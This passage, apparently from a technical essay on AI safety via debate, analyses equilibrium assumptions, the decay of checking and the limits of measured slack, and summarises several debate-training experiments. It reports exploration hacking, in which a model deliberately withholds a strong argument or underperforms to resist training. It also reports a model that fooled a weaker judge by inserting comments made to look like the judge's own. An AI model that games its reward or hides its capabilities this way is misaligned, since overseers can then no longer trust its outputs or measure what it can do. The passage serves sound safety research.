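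The theorems also describe the average of all past strategies, but developers normally deploy the latest network. Averaging the weights of several networks does not produce the average of their strategies. To match the theorems, a developer could keep many saved versions and pick one at random for each question. In prover-estimator debate, however, this would make Alice's strategy random, and the proof gives Bob a reply only to one fixed strategy.

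Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case does not show that gradient descent reaches an equilibrium. They note that algorithms can quickly solve a game in which one player commits first if all the game's strategies fit in a table, but debate is not such a game. They worry that training might settle at a local equilibrium. It might also take a very long time, because a model may need enormous argument trees to turn knowledge it has learned from examples into step-by-step arguments.

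Errors by the judge make learning harder still. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the best non-random learner makes d mistakes when no verdicts are corrupted, but k corrupted verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. That result assumes the debaters cooperate to learn the truth. In another example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters who minimise regret can get half the answers wrong. A trainer who doesn't know the right answers can't directly reward debaters for cooperating to learn the truth.

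### When honesty makes checking decay

Irving and colleagues described a cycle that could keep debaters from settling into honest play. Both debaters first learn to be honest and to point out flaws. With no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The lying game shows why this can happen. If Alice lies with probability p, checking every time earns Bob 0.31p more reward than never checking. The difference is 0.155 when she lies half the time but only 0.00031 when she lies once in 1,000 debates. If she never lies, his reward gives him no reason to keep his skill at checking. Once he checks less than about 97% of the time, Alice again gets more reward from lying than from honesty.

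Fully honest play is unstable if checking reduces Bob's reward even slightly. Suppose a length penalty takes 0.001 from his reward whenever he writes out a check. He then gains by checking only if Alice lies in more than 0.32% of debates. If she lies less often, he stops checking, which gives her a reason to lie more.

Low average regret doesn't rule out such a cycle. If one of 50 saved versions of Alice's network always lies and the others never do, her average strategy lies 2% of the time, but a developer who happens to deploy the lying version gets only false answers.

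Training against a pool of earlier opponents can help, though Irving and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to work. If 5% of Bob's opponents are old versions of Alice that always lie, checking remains worth 0.0155 per debate to him even after the current Alice becomes honest. Self-play can also succeed without an opponent pool, since later versions of the Go program AlphaGo didn't use the one that the first version had. In 2018, Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play.

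### Strategies that training never tries

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but it can only reinforce what a model does. A model can deliberately exploit this limit, which is called exploration hacking. For example, it can avoid ever using a strong counterargument in order to hide it from people.

Developers would then underestimate the slack. Suppose Bob wins 45% of debates, and the best alternative he has tried wins 45.5%, but a rebuttal he never writes would win 60%. His measured slack is 0.005, and his true slack is 0.15. With a reward gap of 0.5, developers using the measured slack would conclude that Alice gets at most 2% of questions wrong, when she could get up to 60% wrong. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, both may avoid the same argument, and developers won't learn that it exists from either debater's reward.

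A model can also miss a good strategy by chance. If it writes a decisive rebuttal only once in a million attempts on average, it has about a 90% chance of never writing one in 100,000 attempts.

Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up much reward. One proposal is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward drops, Bob had room to improve. Another is to draw many samples from a trusted model and see how much reward the best ones earn. Both tests give only a lower limit on forgone reward, because a better strategy may exist even if the test doesn't find it. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to obtain robust guarantees, but one advantage of measuring forgone reward is that it doesn't require a definition of scheming.

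Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that sufficiently capable language models could resist reinforcement learning in this way. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that weaker judges and longer debates can slow the removal of deliberate underperformance, which suggests that debate may be more exposed to the problem than ordinary reinforcement learning is.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

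Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A majority vote of stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

The estimator learned after every round of debates. Its penalty for each subclaim was the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 if the subclaim was true, 0 if false). The prover learned by reinforcement only every fifth round, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training lasted at most 100 rounds, so the prover received no more than 20 updates.

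Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 without a clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model hardly changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and nearly all of the estimator's probabilities were close to 0.5.

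Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based learning, and argue that model size alone doesn't explain it. But they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as likely contributors. They didn't supervise the quality of the subclaims or run any tests with deliberately obfuscated arguments.

The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment gives little evidence about where successful training would lead. The game was also no longer zero-sum, because the estimator was trained to match the stand-in judge's labels rather than to minimise the prover's reward. The failure is therefore better evidence that the protocol is hard to train than that its equilibrium is dishonest.

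### Training against a weaker judge

Larger models have learned a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem and Bob writes a critique. A weaker model that stays fixed during training, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share.

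When Alice trained with a critic, her accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. With the same judge but no critic, her accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while her reward kept rising. She had learned to mislead the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. This behaviour didn't appear when she trained with a critic.

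When an answer key supplied the reward, accuracy reached 77.3%, so the same model could learn to answer another 2.6% of problems correctly. If a right answer earns 0.5 more than a wrong one, and Alice could argue for the additional right answers just as persuasively, switching to them would raise her average reward by about 0.013. As a rough estimate, her slack in the debate game would then be at least that large. Most of her remaining errors probably occur on problems the model can't yet solve, and the reward gap alone can't prevent those errors.

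Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles, since the win rate in self-play can stay constant while both debaters keep changing. They paired each saved version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. The debaters improved until about 40% of the way through training and then became fairly stable, with no clear cycling. But about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong, so Bob always had errors to find. Irving and colleagues feared that checking would decay, but this would begin only once such errors were rare.

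The debate's success depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early experiments without a word limit, he wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem. When Bob almost always wins, a right answer gets hardly more reward than a wrong one, so debaters could be close to equilibrium at almost any error rate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but leave Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues found that, with access to the correct answers, Bob could learn to recognise wrong solutions, but that learning to convince the judge of the right verdict was much slower.

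Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. This is encouraging for cases where lying noticeably reduces reward, but they call it a relatively mild test because they didn't try to remove a dishonest habit that the model had learned through training.

### Win rates as estimates of the reward gap

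Measured win rates give a rough idea of Δ. Suppose one debater defends the right answer, the other defends a wrong one, and the judge picks the right side with probability J. The honest debater then wins with probability J and the dishonest one with probability 1 − J, a difference of 2J − 1.

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player won on 88.9% of images when the players revealed six pixels to the judge, and on 85.2% when they revealed four. With six pixels, the estimated gap is 0.78, so a slack of 0.019 would keep errors within 5%. With four, the estimated gap is 0.70, and a slack of 0.018 would do the same.

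If these gaps held in training, a slack of about 0.02 would be enough. Reaching it at the standard rate takes a few thousand rounds instead of hundreds of billions, ignoring the number of strategies. But this judge decided the whole question, whereas Δ is so small in recursive protocols because the judge rules on only one small step of a very long argument. We therefore can't infer from these win rates that prover-estimator debate has a gap anywhere near 0.8.

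An average win rate can also hide the questions on which lies tend to win. If lies win 10% of debates overall, they might win one time in ten on every question, or they might always win on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest. In the second case, a debater could lie on that tenth without losing any reward. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises research suggesting that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, though a diverse panel of judges may reduce the risk. The rates also depend on the debaters, since a better liar might win more often and a better opponent might expose more lies. Δ, by contrast, assumes an opponent who punishes errors as well as possible.

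Kenton and colleagues track the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. If the judge accepts answers as often as Alice gets them right, this coefficient equals the difference between the win rates of right and wrong answers. For example, if Alice is right 75% of the time and the judge accepts 75% of her answers, a coefficient of 0.5 means right answers win 87.5% of the time and wrong ones 37.5%. The coefficient stayed stable for much longer with a critic than without one, so the difference in win rates probably did too. However, Alice tends to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge may also be less reliable, so measuring Δ properly would require comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem.

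Training can raise judge accuracy and so widen the estimated gap. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported such an increase. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also found higher accuracy after selecting debate prompts by how often they won, but calls this relatively weak evidence about optimal play. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weak judge only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

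Winning more debates doesn't always make a debater more accurate. The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. On ten programming problems without a critic, stronger selection raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy, so the judge was rewarding some errors. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy. Selecting the best critiques instead of typical ones made almost no further difference, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

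Across these experiments, selection among about ten samples could raise Alice's win rate by more than 20 percentage points. Her slack before selection was therefore above 0.2, since she already sometimes played a better strategy. Slack that large can be detected with few debates, but a slack of 0.0000024 is much harder to detect, because measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error that small takes about 40 billion debates.
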